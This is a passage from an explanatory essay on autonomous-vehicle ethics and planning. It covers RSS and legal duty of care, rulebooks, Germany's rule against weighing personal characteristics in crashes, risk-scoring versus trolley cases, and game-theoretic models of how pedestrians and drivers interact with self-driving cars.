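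That figure assumes the oncoming driver also brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the idea that a careful car must never affect anyone else's driving, because a car that followed this principle when changing lanes would block traffic. A pass can therefore be safe under RSS and still break the German rule against hindering oncoming traffic.

D'Amato and colleagues find RSS stricter than the law in another respect. They draw three zones around an AV. If someone enters the outer zone, the AV may have to give up a comfortable ride. The middle zone is the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care, and entry into the inner zone means a collision. They say the RSS following distance is considerably larger than the duty of care requires, because RSS is designed to guarantee that no collision occurs. A middle zone that is too large could also prevent an AV from making a feasible escape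 when it owes care to several people at once.

### Proof by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to proofs because they doubted that test driving could establish safety. They put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. They assumed that the public would demand machines a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident per billion hours, or 30 billion miles.

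Even 30 billion miles without a death would be weak evidence. If the true rate is exactly one in a billion hours, the chance of seeing no fatal accident in a billion hours is

(1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

A car whose rate is somewhat above the target could also pass by luck. To have 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the target, a company would need to drive about three times the distance without a fatal accident. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing one line of planning code would mean starting again. They do not think simulation solves the problem, because a new version of the software might do something odd once in a hundred million cases that confuses human drivers, and a simulator that worked well for the old version might not reproduce that confusion.

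The argument depends heavily on the safety target, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took from air bags and aviation. Showing that an AV is about as safe as a human takes a thousandth of the driving distance, and injuries and minor crashes are common enough to provide evidence sooner. Even with their proofs, they need on the order of 100,000 hours of recorded driving to test whether the sensors detect what is there.

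### Who sets the assumptions

The engineering body IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum that developers must assume about what other road users might foreseeably do. According to the working group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction and does not guarantee that a vehicle is safe. A companion document, IEEE 3321, helps developers find and check numerical values for the assumptions.

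IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) lists eight companies as voting members of the group: Aurora, Denso, Fortellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators attend occasionally as observers. The group had approved an amendment that adds more scenarios and kinds of road user, and planned to issue it that summer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulation to settle what a car may assume about other road users, but in this group the votes belong to companies that build or supply AVs.

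### Rulebooks

RSS gives a car rules for avoiding dangerous situations, but an AV also needs a way to choose which rule to break when it cannot follow them all. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for this that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a path breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds the car spends above 45 km/h, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. A rule against hurting people might measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies.

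A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. Path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, x does better than y on some higher-ranked rule. With a complete ranking, the planner compares paths on the top rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. A shorter travel time can't make up for a worse result on a higher-ranked rule. The ranking also prevents a large intrusion on a vehicle from outweighing a small one on a pedestrian, which can happen when rules are weighted.

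One of their examples is a car stuck behind a stationary vehicle. A 1 in the table means that the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Stays blocked | Passes too close | Crosses the lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past in lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Getting past has the highest priority here, so stopping is the least preferred option. The car crosses the line if clearance ranks above lane-keeping, and stays in its lane and passes with less clearance if lane-keeping ranks higher. If the rulebook ranks neither above the other, the developer chooses. Censi and colleagues got both behaviours from the planner for their test car, a Renault Zoe, by swapping the two priorities.

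Another of their experiments shows how ranking collisions can change what the car does. They fed the planner false input that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When every collision counted equally, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. When avoiding a collision that was the car's fault took priority over avoiding one that someone else caused, the planner kept the car in its lane, where it hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed but was not at fault.

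Rulebooks also partly answer Goodall, because a rule that measures kinetic energy distinguishes a mild crash from a severe one. But Censi and colleagues rank outcomes, and a planner has to choose before the outcome is certain. If engineers put the expected energy of a crash at the top of a strict ranking, even the slightest reduction in it would justify any delay, and the AV might never leave the kerb. They would need to decide how small a risk the car may ignore, which is the same kind of choice as setting the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk. Rulebooks can also still include weights, because developers may merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum.

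NuTonomy's working rulebook had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all of the law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including one rule against scaring farm animals. Engineers can let the car learn some lower-ranked details, such as how much clearance local drivers leave, while the safety rules keep top priority. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulation, after public debate, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, because they do not think engineers should decide them.

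### The ban on weighing personal characteristics

In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published twenty rules for automated driving. The ninth forbids software to distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the rule. Under the same rule, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

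The commission's rules were advice, but the German parliament made part of them law in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, as adopted that year, requires a driverless vehicle to have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing damage. If every option would cause some harm, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger human lives, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for fully automated vehicles, contains a similar ban. As adopted in 2022, it also forbids a manufacturer to rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

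The ban is a hard constraint on the information a planner may use. It rules out acting on the preferences that D'Amato and colleagues criticise in the Moral Machine, an online survey in which American respondents tended to prefer that those who died be old, obese or have a criminal record. It is less clear whether the ban covers helmets. Gerdes and Thornton repeat Goodall's example of a car that chooses to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet because he is more likely to survive than one without. Such a car would punish people for protecting themselves, but a helmet is not obviously a personal characteristic. The wording of section 1e also does not plainly settle whether a car may swerve towards one person to save five, because the number of people in danger is not a characteristic of any of them.

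The ban also applies only when danger to life is unavoidable. An AV deciding how much room to give a cyclist can avoid the danger by waiting, so the ban does not determine how much extra risk the AV may impose on the cyclist to get its passengers there sooner.

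## 2016 onward: the proposal to treat crash ethics as risk management

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot published the case of a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workmen. Its driver can steer onto another track, where the trolley will kill one. Other philosophers have varied the case to find out why people judge similar choices differently. Most people accept turning the trolley but not pushing a large man off a bridge to stop it, although each act kills one person to save five. When journalists and researchers began writing about AV crashes, they put the car's software in the driver's place. In one version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the AV must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its passenger.

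Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defines a trolley case by four conditions. The AV has two possible actions, it knows what each will cause, each distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties, and neither action satisfies every party.

Noah Goodall, who raised the objection about the 1% chance of escape, argued in 2016 that real driving seldom meets the first two conditions. At the tunnel, the AV could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, which would avoid the child if the child moved just far enough. The AV would also have to rely on uncertain estimates, such as a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement, a 70% chance that she will run out, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Goodall still uses trolley cases to test whether a proposed ethical system gives absurd answers. But he worries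 that if people treat these cases as the whole subject, critics can dismiss AV ethics because the cases are so improbable.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Goodall's alternative is risk management, which governments and industries already apply to flooding and radiation. Goodall (2017) takes examples from routine driving in the lecture slides *Risk Management*. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 1.7 metres to spare, and its position in the lane determines how much room each neighbour has. The gap to the car in front is also a choice. Goodall cites calculations for the American doctrine that a driver must be able to stop within the distance she can see. Depending on what an AV is allowed to assume about how the vehicle ahead stops, the gap could be 2.21 to 2.63 seconds, which would let a motorway lane carry 1,367 vehicles an hour, or 0.29 to 0.88 seconds, which would let it carry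 4,108.

Goodall scores such options much as the Munich planner does, by multiplying the magnitude of each possible outcome by its likelihood and adding up the results. Magnitudes can also be measured in money, which lets a planner compare injuries with delays. Goodall uses figures from the US Department of Transportation, which values preventing one death at $9.6 million and an hour of local travel time at $14.10.

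Waiting half a minute behind a bicycle then costs one passenger about 12 cents. If one close pass in ten million kills the cyclist, the risk of death costs 96 cents, so the AV should wait. With nine passengers on board, the delay costs $1.06 and the AV should pass, even though the danger to the cyclist is the same.

### The AV behind the truck

Goodall's main illustration comes from a Google patent, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015). In the example, an AV has stopped behind a large truck and cannot see the traffic light properly. It could move into the left lane for a better view. Knowing the light's state has a value of 100. The AV has a 60% chance of reading the light correctly from where it is and a 90% chance from the left lane, so moving would raise the expected value by 90 − 60 = 30.

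Against this gain, the AV adds up the risks of moving.

| Bad event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the AV | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the AV | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the AV from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The AV hits a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The camera loses its present view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
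| Another sensor loses information | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 0% or 100% | 0 or 50 |

If the AV is going straight on, the penalties total 8 and the score is 30 − 8 = 22. This is above the example's threshold of 10, so the AV changes lanes. If it plans to turn right, the penalties total 58 and the AV stays in its lane.

Teller and Lombrozo offer these numbers only as illustrations, but they show how a table of magnitudes contains unstated moral judgements. Spoiling a right turn has a magnitude of 50, and hitting a pedestrian 100,000. If nothing else were at stake, the AV would therefore accept up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid spoiling the turn, which few people would agree to if asked directly.

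The answer also depends on estimates of very rare events. If the chance of hitting a pedestrian were 13 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the score would fall from 22 to 10 and the AV would no longer have a reason to move. An engineer would need a lot of data to tell these two probabilities apart. Goodall notes on his slide about the patent that the calculation should also account for uncertainty.

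A patent does not show that any car uses the method, but the company kept the idea in its portfolio. Waymo owns a later patent with the same title and inventors (Teller and Lombrozo, 2022).

### The case for a risk score

Goodall argues that a risk score always yields an action, even if that action is to hold course. An AV whose rules conflict might get stuck, as Asimov's robot Speedy did, and stop on a fast road. Always having an action to take is an advantage over software with only hard constraints, but not much of one over Gerdes and Thornton's soft constraints, which also let the planner rank every path.

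He also expects the calculations to help investigators find out why the car moved after a crash has occurred. In the truck example, they could see that the AV had estimated a 0.03% chance of a collision from behind, and ask where that figure came from. If it came from a neural network, they might not be able to trace it further, but they could still check whether similar predictions had been accurate.

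The third claimed advantage is that people can adjust the system. The probabilities can be updated, automatically or by hand, in light of new experience, and the magnitudes can be changed when public preferences change. Goodall also allows engineers to choose magnitudes just because they make the car drive in a way that seems reasonable. This weakens the claim to transparency, because an engineer who raises the magnitude for hitting a pedestrian until the car stops alarming people has chosen a number to produce that behavior, and it no longer reflects what anyone thinks a life is worth.

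According to Goodall's slides, engineers and other experts should in theory calculate the probabilities, while a separate group of elected officials, regulators and juries should decide the magnitudes. But Goodall also reports that, in its 2016 guidelines, the American road safety regulator asked AV developers to consider ethics, then dropped the request in 2017, which left any specific ethical standards to industry.

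### Moving risk onto other people

Goodall concedes that a lower total risk can be unfair to someone. His example is a second Google patent, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2014), which describes an AV with a truck on one side and a small car on the other. The AV moves off-centre, towards the small car. To use invented numbers, driving in the centre might carry a risk of 6 units for the truck driver and 4 for the car driver, and moving over might change these to 3 and 5. The total falls from 10 to 8, so a planner that minimises total risk moves over, even though this puts the driver of the small car in more danger without her consent.

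Goodall presumes that the AV does this because hitting a small car would do less damage, but Dolgov and Urmson say the reason is that trucks tend to wobble. They do cite crash severity to explain why an AV should leave a wide gap beside motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians. They also suggest treating the gap to a pedestrian as a hard constraint and the gap to a small vehicle as a soft one.

The correction does not remove Goodall's objection and may strengthen it. If the truck's wobbling creates the danger, the small car's driver takes on part of a risk that someone else produced. Goodall thinks the public might accept this if companies explained how their software divides risk and could justify the division. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, similarly say that putting AVs on the road reallocates risk as well as removing some of it.

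Another fault concerns the value of a statistical life. The $9.6 million figure comes from the extra wages that workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Governments can use it to decide which junction to rebuild, but it does not entitle anyone to kill a person for $9.6 million, and nobody consults it when deciding whether to rescue trapped miners. An AV's choice in an unavoidable crash may be closer to rescuing miners than to rebuilding a junction. Goodall therefore suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply, perhaps exponentially, as death becomes more likely.

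This repair has a cost of its own. Squaring each person's probability of death is a simple way to give likely deaths more weight. One certain death then scores 1. If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 1,000 chance, the score is

100,000 × (1/1,000)² = 0.1,

although about 100 of them will die. A planner with this formula would accept 100 expected deaths to avoid one certain death. A gentler curve would produce less extreme results, but someone has to decide how many statistical lives it is right to lose for the sake of one person whose death is almost sure.

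The last fault Goodall describes is unintended discrimination. An AV might leave a longer gap behind heavy vehicles because they do more damage in a crash. Over many miles, it would then hit small, cheap cars disproportionately often. If poorer people own most of those cars, they would be hit more often, even though the software has no data on income. Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics would not prevent this, because it does not cover following distances.

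### Hansson's seven questions

These problems do not show up in a total, so Goodall turns to Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk. Hansson distinguishes those who are exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. One person can have several of these roles. An AV's passenger, for example, accepts some danger in return for the trip. Hansson's seven questions, in paraphrase, have awkward answers when an AV passes close to a cyclist.

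| Question | The close pass |
|---|---|
| How far do the exposed people benefit? | The cyclist gains little except that the car is no longer behind. |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | The passengers save time and the cyclist bears most of the danger. |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it fairer? | Waiting for a wider gap would move some of the cost to the passengers. |
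| How far do the exposed people decide about their exposure? | The cyclist chose to ride on the road but not how much room the AV leaves. |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | The cyclist cannot see the AV's planned path or its weights. |
| Are there people whom nobody can inform or include? | Nobody knows in advance which cyclists the fleet will pass. |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | The company does if quicker trips attract customers. |

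Hansson's questions could have different answers for two fleets with the same expected number of injuries. One company might publish its passing distances after consulting cyclists, while the other keeps them secret. The questions come with no formula for combining the answers, so an AV could not use them to choose a path. People would have to use them earlier, when deciding how the planner should work and who should approve it.

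### Objections to the analogy

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids also criticised the comparison with trolley cases in 2016. They objected that it leaves out who is responsible for a collision. Trolley cases do not usually include details such as whether one of the people in danger ran a red light. Their most disputed claim is that reasoning about risk is "categorically different from reasoning about known facts and certain outcomes". A person exposed to a 1% risk of death is unharmed in 99 cases out of 100, and a principle about whom one may kill does not settle whom one may expose to such a risk. Nyholm was still examining the comparison in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023).

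Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, doubts that an AV could ever be in a trolley case. As Keeling summarises the argument, a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can probably avoid the dilemma, and a car too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose who gets hurt. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* goes further and claims that an emergency stop is the best response to all such cases in the real world. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip, so a car that swerves gives up some of its braking.

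An emergency stop is a good default, but it does not settle every case. Goodall described a bus that swerves into an AV's lane on a two-lane bridge. Braking slows the AV but not the bus, and the alternative is to hit the side of the bridge. The AV has to compare two uncertain crashes, which is the kind of problem risk management addresses.

Himmelreich has two further objections. Trolley cases suit top-down design, but much current AI relies on neural networks. They also concern what one individual should do, but a society whose members disagree about morality needs a compromise.

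### Keeling's defence

Keeling replies that a case can be informative even if it never happens. Physicists use the ideal gas law, which describes particles that take up no space, because it also predicts roughly how real gases behave. Similarly, a simplified case can show whether a feature of an act matters morally. Foot compared the trolley driver with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Both could save five people by killing one, yet most people think the surgeon must not kill the patient. Foot's explanation is that the driver chooses between killing one and killing five, while the surgeon chooses between killing one and letting five die.

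Keeling constructs a road version. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the AV brakes, he will slide into the pedestrians and kill them. If it accelerates into him, he will die but they will be safe. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the AV to brake, so minimising harm cannot be all that matters. He uses this to argue against de Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who had written that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. That is a little unfair, since a main goal need not be the only one, but the example does count against a planner that only minimises expected injuries.

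His answer to Nyholm and Smids uses the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The AV does not know which of several possible worlds it is in. Let cr(w) be its degree of belief that w is the actual world, and let u(a, w) be the moral value of what happens if it takes action a in that world. It should choose the action with the highest

expected utility of a = cr(w₁) × u(a, w₁) + … + cr(wₙ) × u(a, wₙ).

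Probabilities enter the formula through cr but do not determine u, which measures how good or bad each outcome is. Keeling argues that trolley cases help us work out u, and that it makes no sense to calculate expected utility before deciding what counts as utility.

Some numbers make the point clearer. Suppose the motorcyclist has a 50% chance of killing four pedestrians, and that he survives unless the AV hits him. If every death has a value of −1, then

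brake: 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −2
accelerate: 1 × (−1) = −1,

and the AV should kill him. If a death that the AV causes is three times as bad as one that it allows, accelerating scores −3 and the AV should brake. The probabilities are the same in both calculations. Only the judgement about killing has changed, and no amount of crash data could supply it.

This is a good reply to the claim that risk makes trolley cases irrelevant, but Nyholm and Smids are still partly right. If a fleet that always moves towards the smaller car caused as many injuries as one that picks a side at random, many people would think the second fairer because it shares out the danger. A case with certain outcomes cannot test that opinion, since it contains no risk to share. Keeling could include fairness in u, because he defines outcomes very broadly, but he would need examples that involve risk to decide how much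 it matters. He accepts that risky choices also raise the problem of how to compare utilities across possible worlds.

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that trolley cases are a tool for studying intuitions but thinks they offer nothing new to ethical theory or to the programming of AVs. Keeling's argument does not depend on their offering anything new. Philosophers have long known about the difference between killing and letting die, and the question for AVs is whether the people who choose a planner's values have taken it into account.

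### Systems that learn

Keeling concedes a lot to Himmelreich's objection about neural networks. Some philosophers have written algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return a permitted action. One, by Derek Leben, compares each person's chance of survival under each action and protects whoever is worst off. Keeling thinks the objection is decisive against such algorithms, because an AV may not know how many people are in danger and engineers do not build AV software that way.

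He defends the use of trolley cases by separating a criterion of rightness, which explains why an act is right, from a decision procedure, a method for choosing what to do. A utilitarian can believe that the best act is the one with the best results and still advise people to be grateful and kind instead of calculating. Likewise, designers can use the distinction between killing and letting die to decide what an AV should learn and how to judge its behaviour, but the AV itself does not have to reason about it.

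Keeling's example is a principle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. It allows a death that results from the event that saves a larger number of people, but not a death that is merely a means to saving them. The principle allows turning the trolley, because the five are safe whether or not anyone is on the other track. It rules out pushing the man off the bridge, because his body has to stop the trolley. Training a network only to reduce total injuries would not discourage it from using one road user as a buffer to protect others. A design team could check whether a system had learned to do this, which makes Keeling's answer workable as long as the tests would reveal the behavior.

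*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) takes trolley cases much more literally. It treats every junction where a collision is imminent as some form of trolley problem and proposes training an AV component on human preferences. A utilitarian version minimises casualties, and a Kantian version does not use a person merely as an instrument, whatever the outcome. The proposal avoids Himmelreich's objection about learning but not Goodall's objection about uncertainty. A car approaching such a junction can usually brake by different amounts, and it cannot predict with certainty who will be hurt.

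Learning from preferences also raises Himmelreich's question about social choice. Keeling agrees that an AV's values need broad acceptance, but denies that acceptance is enough. Most people accept laws against theft and murder, but those laws also rest partly on moral arguments. If a majority wanted AVs to follow an immoral principle, there would still be a moral reason to refuse. Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics already overrides some popular preferences in this way.

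### Killing, consent and desert in a risk score

In 2026, Tolksdorf and colleagues defined ethical driving as considering the costs and benefits of an AV's actions for all road users. Whether this definition is adequate depends on how much of morality can be expressed as costs.

Risk management can treat the difference between killing and letting die as a weight, as in the motorcyclist example, but not as an absolute prohibition. With a weight of three, the AV brakes when four pedestrians are at risk. When eight are at risk, braking scores −4, so the AV kills the motorcyclist. Someone who thinks this is wrong however many pedestrians are at risk would need to add a hard constraint to the score and set a threshold for how probable a death must be before the constraint applies. The distinction also gives little help in routine driving, because wherever an AV positions itself between the truck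 and the small car, any risk it creates is a risk of doing harm rather than allowing it.

Consent is harder to express as a risk weight. A planner can give less weight to danger for passengers, who chose the trip, than to danger for a cyclist, who did not. But a weight is someone else's guess about what a person would accept. Suppose an AV could protect a pedestrian by letting another car bump it at low speed. The AV's owner might gladly agree, or she might refuse. A formula can record her answer if someone has asked her, but it cannot replace asking her. Nobody can ask the cyclist, so the nearest substitute for consent is a public decision, in which cyclists have a say, about passing distances.

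Desert, the idea that people's conduct affects how others should treat them, is the easiest to put into a formula and perhaps the most dangerous. Goodall reports that in the 19 months before February 2016, another driver rear-ended Google's AV in 7 of its 12 crashes. He asks whether an AV should brake more gently to spare a driver who is following too closely, even if this puts its own passengers at more risk. The tailgater is to blame for the short gap, so a planner could give his injuries half their usual weight. But it would have to infer blame from a few seconds of sensor data, and a driver who looks like a tailgater may have just changed lanes to avoid something else. The lower weight would also apply to a child in his back seat, unless the AV detected the child and weighed her injuries separately.

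## 2016 onward: other road users as players in a game

An AV turning left across a busy American road can wait a very long time if its planner uses a fixed forecast of how other cars will move. The planner predicts that each oncoming car will keep its steady speed, and in heavy traffic a long enough gap may never appear. Human drivers manage the turn because someone sees them waiting and slows down, a response the forecast leaves out.

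The risk scores that Goodall favours can have the same weakness. In the example of the AV behind the truck, the chance that an oncoming vehicle hits the AV is fixed at 0.01%, however the oncoming driver reacts when she sees the AV pull out. A game-theoretic model instead treats her as a player with her own aims.

### A crossing game

Suppose an AV and a pedestrian reach the same point on a street where neither clearly has priority. Each must go or yield without knowing what the other will choose. Going while the other yields has a payoff of 1, yielding has a payoff of 0, and a crash has a payoff of −99. The table gives the pedestrian's payoff first and the AV's second.

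| | AV goes | AV yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −99, −99 | 1, 0 |
| Pedestrian yields | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the AV goes with probability q, a pedestrian who goes can expect

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−99) = 1 − 100q.

Yielding is worth 0, so she should go if q is below 0.01 and yield if it is above. At exactly 0.01, both choices are equally good for her. The same calculation applies to the AV, so if each goes with probability 0.01, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, and game theorists call it mixed because both players leave their choice to chance.

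This equilibrium is not good for either side. The two collide once in 10,000 encounters, and 98% of the time they both stand and wait. Each gets an average payoff of zero, the same as by always yielding. The game has two other equilibria, in which one side always goes and the other always yields. These avoid collisions, but one side gets all the benefit. If pedestrians know that AVs always yield, q is zero, so the pedestrian goes every time.

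Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, predicts that pedestrians will take advantage of cautious AVs on city streets. As he explains in an earlier summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), pedestrians today usually give way even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or not paying attention. This risk deters them even though nobody intends it as a threat. An AV that is always sober and obeys the law removes the risk, so pedestrians can cross "with impunity" wherever the car has room to brake. Millard-Ball imagines that by 2050 city centres are gridlocked and children play basketball on residential streets.

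There is still little evidence for the claim that pedestrians may take advantage of AVs once they understand them. In support of it, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a questionnaire, an analysis of video recordings and Millard-Ball's own model. The claim also assumes that people can tell which cars are AVs. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball recognises this, and that uncertainty about who is driving may keep people on the pavement during a slow rollout.

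In the crossing game, that caution could end once AVs exceed a certain share of traffic. Suppose human drivers fail to stop 5% of the time, AVs always stop, and pedestrians cannot tell them apart. When AVs make up 80% of traffic, the chance that the next car fails to stop is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Above that share, a pedestrian gains by crossing every time, even though the remaining human drivers still fail to stop 5% of the time. An article in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes ongoing simulations of such mixed traffic. The models suggest that differences between AVs and human drivers could cause more crashes during the transition.

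### Keeping a small threat alive

People approaching each other on a street can watch and adjust, so a model with a single choice is too simple. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models a series of choices in a game called sequential chicken. Two players approach a crossing point at right angles on a grid. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to advance one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but a crash is much worse. Neither player can steer or signal, so speed is the only clue to what the other intends. A computer solves the game by working backwards from the possible endings. It treats each earlier position as a small game like the one in the table, with payoffs equal to the values of the positions that could follow.

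In this model, as in the simpler one, a car that always yields never makes progress, which engineers call the freezing robot problem. A car that follows the best strategy sometimes keeps going, and very occasionally this ends in a crash. Camara and Fox explain that some pedestrians give way because of the small chance of a crash.

In sequential chicken, the player who would lose more in a crash yields more often. The mixed equilibrium of the crossing game gives the opposite result. If a crash meant a loss of 999 for the pedestrian and 99 for the AV, the AV would go only once in a thousand encounters and the pedestrian once in a hundred, because each side's frequency depends on what the other would lose. A modeller's choice of equilibrium can therefore reverse the prediction. The sequential result fits everyday experience better, since people tend to give way to heavy vehicles. Camara and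 Fox suggest that this could even make it rational for someone in a hurry to buy a large SUV, until other drivers buy them too.

The size of the threat needed depends on how much people fear a collision, and experiments have given very different estimates of that fear. Camara and Fox's team used laser scanners to track pairs of people who walked towards each other in a laboratory and had to negotiate for space. Only 11% of their actions departed from the model's best strategy, but they behaved as if a collision was about as bad as losing three seconds. Participants who faced a car in virtual reality acted as if avoiding a collision was worth almost unlimited time. If going saves a person one second and a collision is as bad as losing three, the AV would have to keep going in a quarter of encounters to deter people. If people consider a collision almost infinitely bad, the slightest doubt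 about whether the AV will stop is enough to deter them. Camara and Fox consider the virtual reality results more realistic, because people in the safe laboratory experiment seemed to treat the task as a competition.

They do not recommend programming an AV to hit people. They call this "clearly an undesirable and unethical solution" and point out that a court might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They look instead for penalties that are milder but more frequent. If the AV could impose a penalty of 4 in place of 99, it would have to do so with probability

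1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2,

or in one encounter out of five. Proposals include sounding the horn and spraying water at people who deliberately block the car. Camara and Fox chose to study a third option, driving close enough to make an over-assertive pedestrian uncomfortable.

Some distances are more than uncomfortable. Suppose an AV is moving at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), responds in half a second and has a tyre friction of 0.7. It needs

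5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 0.7 × 9.81) ≈ 4.3 metres

to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about 1.4 seconds to pass in front of a car 1.9 metres wide, and the AV travels 6.8 metres in that time. If she starts across when it is between 4.3 and 6.8 metres away, she cannot get clear unless it brakes. Camara and Fox call this the trust zone, because her safety depends on a decision that the car makes.

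An AV that deliberately drives into this zone puts her at risk to save its passengers' time, even if it plans to stop, because its brakes could fail or the road could be icy. The threat might also lose its effect as people learned that the car always stopped, which would give engineers a reason to make it more frightening. Workshops and surveys reported by the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund, a British transport charity, found broad support for the principle that self-driving vehicles "should not take risks to save time or to reduce cost". A threat that relies on a real chance of collision breaks that principle, however small the chance. Sounding a horn probably does not, though Camara and Fox note that the legal status of deliberately imposing even small penalties on the public is unclear.

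The argument for a threat also assumes that the AV can only yield or drive on. Millard-Ball describes what planners could do instead, such as putting up fences, enforcing laws against jaywalking or giving some streets over to pedestrians. These measures have drawbacks too, but a city can debate them in public.

### How much drivers care about each other

The crossing game assumes that each player cares only about its own payoff. A driver who brakes to let someone turn left does not behave like that. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, add a measure from psychology called social value orientation, an angle that states how much weight a person gives to other people's benefit relative to her own:

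utility = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other's reward.

Suppose that braking for an AV lowers an oncoming driver's reward by 2 and raises the AV's by 5, and that both rewards are zero if she drives on. The table shows how much utility four kinds of driver get from braking.

| Orientation | Angle | Her utility if she brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | −45° | −4.9 |
| Egoistic | 0° | −2.0 |
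| Prosocial | 45° | 2.1 |
| Altruistic | 90° | 5.0 |

She brakes if her utility is above zero, which here requires an angle above about 22°. In the psychological studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40% are egoistic, so a planner that assumes everyone is selfish will often be wrong.

An AV infers other drivers' angles from how they move. Schwarting and colleagues first learned from recordings of human driving what drivers seem to value, such as comfort and progress. Their software predicts a path for each possible angle, compares it with what the driver actually does, and takes the angle with the best match as its estimate. The AV then chooses an angle for itself, calculates a Nash equilibrium for all the vehicles, carries out its own part and repeats the process.

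Their paper uses a leader-follower game only as an illustration, for cars that arrive one after another at a four-way stop. In most traffic it is unclear who leads, so its method models all drivers as responding to one another at the same time. In one simulation, an AV waits to turn left while two egoistic drivers pass. An altruistic driver behind them slows down, and the AV turns through the gap.

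Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on recordings of 92 merges on US Highway 101. The baseline method treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. The table gives each method's mean squared position error relative to the baseline.

| Prediction method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
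| Game with a continually updated angle | 0.753 |

The improvement of about 25% is therefore relative to a method with no interaction. Game theory with selfish players accounts for only 5 percentage points, and most of the gain comes from the angle. Squaring the errors also makes the improvement look larger. The square root of 0.753 is about 0.87, so the typical error in distance fell by about 13%.

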